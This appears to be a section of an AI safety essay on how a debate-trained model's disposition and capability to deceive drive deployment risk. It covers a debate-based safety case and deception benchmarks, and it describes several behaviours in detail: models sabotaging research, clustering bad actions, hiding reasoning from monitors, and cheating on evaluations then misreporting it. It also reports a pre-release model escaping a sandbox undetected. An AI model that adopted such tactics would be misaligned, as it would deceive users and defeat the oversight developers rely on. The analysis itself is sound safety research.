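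## Which of the two decides the risk in deployment, and how each is measured

A debate-trained model that can lie well but almost never does may be safe enough for one job and too dangerous for another, depending on how often people use it, how much harm a single lie can do, and who chooses when it lies.

### Counting the lies that work

Suppose a model produces N outputs, deceives in a fraction d of them, and succeeds in a fraction q of those attempts. Then

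expected successful deceptions = N · d · q.

Here d, the rate at which the model attempts to deceive, measures its disposition. The success rate of those attempts, q, depends on its capability, though a model may not lie as well as it could. If d is 0.05%, the model makes 100 attempts in 200,000 outputs. Debate training that raised q from 10% to 60% without changing d would increase the number of people deceived from 10 to 60, multiplying the harm by six. To undo that increase, the developer would have to reduce d to about 0.008%.

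Both factors count equally in the formula, but d can vary far more. Raising q from 10% to its maximum of 100% multiplies the harm by ten, whereas a deception rate of 0.05% could rise two-thousandfold. In the customer-service experiment, deception rates under the same incentive ranged from zero to over half, while the success rate of lies varied about threefold with the customer's initial trust. When a model serves many people and each lie does limited harm, the total harm will usually depend more on the disposition to deceive than on the capability.

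Developers have begun to estimate such rates from real use. In deployment simulation, a new model answers requests that users originally sent to an older one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that in 0.251% of coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. At that rate, 200,000 such tasks would produce about 500 incidents. Only some would be deception, because the count includes uploading sensitive data to unapproved services as well as making up research results.

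### When someone chooses the moment

The formula underestimates the risk if the model lies mainly when it is likely to succeed. Suppose 160,000 of the 200,000 outputs go to readers who would catch any lie, and 40,000 go to readers who would catch half of them. The average chance of success is 10%. If the model spreads its 100 lies evenly, 20 reach the less careful readers and 10 succeed. If it saves all 100 for those readers, 50 succeed, although the overall lying rate and the average chance of success are unchanged. The customer-service models showed little sign of this, since they lied to distrustful customers about as often as to trusting ones. But debate rewards a model for working out what its judge will believe, and the model would need the same ability to choose which readers to lie to.

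When a user asks for a convincing lie, d drops out of the calculation, and the risk depends on how often the lie works. Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a story to tell bank clerks and can try it on ten of them. If the model's stories work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one clerk believes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, compared with almost 100% if they work 60% of the time.

Capability also weighs more if exposure puts an end to the lying. Suppose a developer withdraws a model the first time anyone catches it in a lie. The expected number of lies that succeed before then is

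q / (1 − q),

which is about 0.1 for a success rate of 10%, 1.5 for 60% and 19 for 95%. The disposition doesn't appear in this expression. A model that lies half as often takes twice as long to get caught and deceives just as many people in the meantime. This assumes that the developer hears of every exposed lie and that the model stays in use long enough to make a mistake. If d is so low that the developer replaces the model before anyone catches it, d matters again.

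### A safety case built on debate

To make a safety case, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a given use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside the company that developed it. They worry that the model might sabotage the research, for example by faking data. One copy of the model works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. (Another copy answers the developers' questions, which needs a separate argument.)

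The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not drift past a somewhat looser limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct outputs. The developer therefore doesn't have to find out what the model believes, because the limit on incorrect outputs covers both lies and sincere mistakes. It doesn't cover statements that are true but misleading, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debates about the finished paper might miss these.

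The third claim depends on continued training. Debates assess every answer and action during deployment, and the developers retrain the model every k steps with the same reward as before. If ρ is the most damage that one decision can do, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Dividing by T gives the loss per decision. The part that comes from the delay before retraining shrinks as T grows, but the other part stays at ρε′, where ρ is the worst damage from one decision and ε′ is the error rate that training cannot remove. An error rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable if a bad decision wastes a day of computing. But if a bad decision could cause a disaster, retraining comes too late, and nobody could verify an error rate low enough to compensate.

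When stakes are low, serious harm takes many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues call the minimum number Z and argue that the model cannot take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 0.1%, and Z is ten. The expected number of errors is one, and if errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But errors could cluster, because a model with the same average could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the next. Without independence, the average guarantees only that the chance is at most one in ten.

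This makes the disposition to deceive matter in a case that seemed not to depend on it. Honest mistakes may cluster by accident, but only a model that intends sabotage would hold back bad actions in order to take them together. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be and require that separate runs cannot coordinate, but neither condition prevents bad actions from clustering within a run.

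For high-stakes uses, they tentatively suggest that developers hold debates about candidate actions before the model carries any out, and look for ways to identify the contexts in which a model would behave badly. They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques, even for low-stakes uses.

### Where the case needs a model that won't deceive, and where one that can't

Several steps in the alignment safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe depend on the model being unable to do something, as well as on its disposition, even though an alignment safety case is by definition about a model that could do great harm but will not.

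| Claim | What the model must not be disposed to do | What the model must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches equilibrium | Hold back winning arguments so that training never reinforces them | Manipulate how training changes its weights |
| Correct answers win | Misrepresent human judgement, where a model stands in for the human judge | Get a false argument past the judge and an opponent of similar strength |
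| Errors stay rare in deployment | Behave well only until training stops, where continued training is impossible | Win the continuing debates with false answers |
| Errors do limited harm | Save up its bad actions for one run | Get a false paper past repeated checks, or escape the datacentre |

Holding back arguments is known as exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any robust guarantee against it a major gap.

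Debate training tends to increase the capability to deceive, because a model arguing the false side practices getting false arguments past a judge. Buhl and colleagues suggest using tests to show that the model standing in for human judges lacks this capability, but they leave open whether this could work for a sufficiently capable judge. It would be harder to show if the developer used the debate-trained network as the judge.

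Repeated checks have a similar weakness. The developers train a version of the model as a checker, hold several debates about each paper, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently catches a false paper 90% of the time, five debates let through one false paper in 100,000. But if the paper exploits a weakness that the judge has every time, repeating the debate doesn't help. The hidden-role games suggest that training can produce this kind of skill, fitted to one opponent.

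### A test of both gates

An experiment could measure both the disposition and the capability to deceive with three models that share a starting point: the original model before debate training, a model trained on assigned sides, and a control trained only on true sides. A frozen copy of the original model could argue the false answers against the control. Both trained models should get the same judge and the same number of updates. Comparing the control with the original would show the effect of practice in persuasion, and comparing the two trained models would isolate the effect of arguing the false side. Because conditional misalignment varies a great deal between random seeds, researchers should train several models of each kind.

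To measure disposition, they would count lies in response to three kinds of prompt:

- **Unassigned questions**, such as why the family in the story is travelling.
- **Near-role prompts**, which resemble a side assignment without being one, such as a request for the case in favor of a policy or for the flaws in a sound proof.
- **Opposite prompts**, such as "do not try to win the argument", since a prompt that forbids a behavior can also trigger it.

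To measure capability, evaluators would ask each model to mislead a listener, using the best prompts they could find, including the debate template. They would then fine-tune each model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 successful lies and measure after each step how many listeners believe the falsehood. The listeners should include models and people not used in training. A curve of success against the number of examples is more useful than a single score, because a gate that blocks deception under clever prompting may still offer almost no protection against fine-tuning. In password-locked models, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of a hidden skill.

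| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The model trained on both sides lies no more than the control on any kind of prompt, but its elicited lies succeed more often | The false side raised capability, and the disposition stayed behind the gate |
| It lies more than the control only on near-role or opposite prompts | The disposition leaks through cues |
| It lies more than the control on unassigned questions too | The gate on disposition has failed |
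| Both trained models lie equally well when asked, and better than the original | The skill comes from debating in general, so removing the false side would not help |
| The model trained on both sides lies better than the control with the debate template but not without it, even after fine-tuning | The capability is gated, at least against this much effort |

Near-role prompts would also let the experiment use fewer prompts. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in lying from 5% to 10%, at the 5% significance level, takes about 430 prompts per model. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is closer to what one might find on unassigned questions, takes about 7,800.

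### Telling a lie from a mistake

Counting lies requires some way of finding out what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, provide one with 1,500 test cases, each built around a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions to check that the answers fit together. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another model then extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares them:

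- **Lie:** the statement under pressure differs from the belief.
- **Inaccuracy:** the belief differs from the truth.

Under these definitions, if a debater wrongly believes the money answer, it is only mistaken when it gives that answer, but it lies if it presents the missionary answer as its own view.

In the 2025 tests, models lied in 27% to 63% of cases, and none of those shown gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Newer models have done much better, although the published scores are hard to compare:

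- Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard runs from about 96% honesty down to about 42%. It counts evasive answers and cases without a clear belief as not lying, and these make up 25% to 35% of responses.
- Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.3%.
- Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that it more often goes along with instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.
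- xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. xAI used a modified version that doesn't count obvious role-play as lying.

The role-play exemption matters for debate because a grader could excuse every speech for the false side as role-play, and perhaps also a false claim made when a user asks for "the best case". The exemption should depend on whether the listener also knows that the model is playing a role, but xAI's rule refers only to what the model knows.

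MASK fits the proposed experiment only in part. Typically 15% to 25% of its pressure prompts directly ask for a statement that contradicts the model's belief, so they measure compliance more than a disposition to deceive. MASK also leaves out lies of omission and doesn't test whether anyone would believe the model's lies. MASK's belief check could still be used with other prompts, but it would fail if a model told the same lie when asked neutrally, because the lie would then be counted as a belief.

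Graders also make mistakes. On 150 examples, the automated verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that lies in half of cases from one that lies in a tenth, but not to measure a rate of 0.05%. At that rate, 200,000 outputs would contain 100 lies. Even a grader that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest answers would raise about 2,000 false alarms, so people would have to check everything it flagged.

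### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the researchers solve the grading problem, ask 3,000 unassigned questions and find no lies at all. The highest rate of lying that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.1%. That would still allow 1,000 lies per million outputs. The model from the start of this section, which lies in 0.05% of outputs, would get through such a test without a single lie about 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so ruling out more than ten lies per million takes 300,000 of them.

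Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, argues that the target for cheating should be very close to zero because agents have many chances a day to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the company's benchmark, had a cheating rate of 0.8%. The benchmark's scenarios give the model an opportunity to cheat, which most ordinary requests don't, so the rate in daily use would be lower.

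The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask and that the model treats both the same way. If the test contains no requests that resemble a side assignment, the limit of 0.1% doesn't apply to them. A model may also notice that it is being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the model acted differently, but it makes a clean result less reassuring. Deployment simulation should help, since real requests look less like a test.

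A deceptive model could also hide its disposition by deliberately lying so rarely that no sample of practical size would detect it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a test of the capability this relies on, which is intentionally taking an action at a very low rate.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Evaluators can get around the limits of sampling by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. One transcript in which a debater plans to invent a quotation is more informative than thousands of outputs without a lie, and it also shows that the debater knew the quotation was false.

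This evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; for earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Lying in answer to a simple question probably takes less thought than solving such problems.

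Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes tests in which OpenAI told models to alter their reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. These results concern what models can do when instructed, so they don't establish how often a model hides its reasoning unprompted. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Debate through self-play uses both, so it might make a model's reasoning less informative even if the judge never sees that reasoning.

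Asking the model what it did is no substitute for measuring its behavior. In another study by the institute, covered in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), five leading models all cheated on security tasks. When questioned, they identified their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive, which suggests that even a model that isn't disposed to hide a lie might fail to report it.

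The institute's sandbox experiment shows why it helps to report willingness and skill separately. Researchers told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. In the weakest environment, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it also refused 64% of the time in that environment, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. A model that never refused but succeeded only 16% of the time would have the same overall rate. But Mythos 5.2 would pose a much greater risk if someone found a way around the refusals, because its rate could then rise towards 45%.

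The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and the models struggled to keep forbidden content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. A deception that has to survive many rounds of questioning may therefore still leave traces, but a single invented quotation needs much less planning and may leave none.
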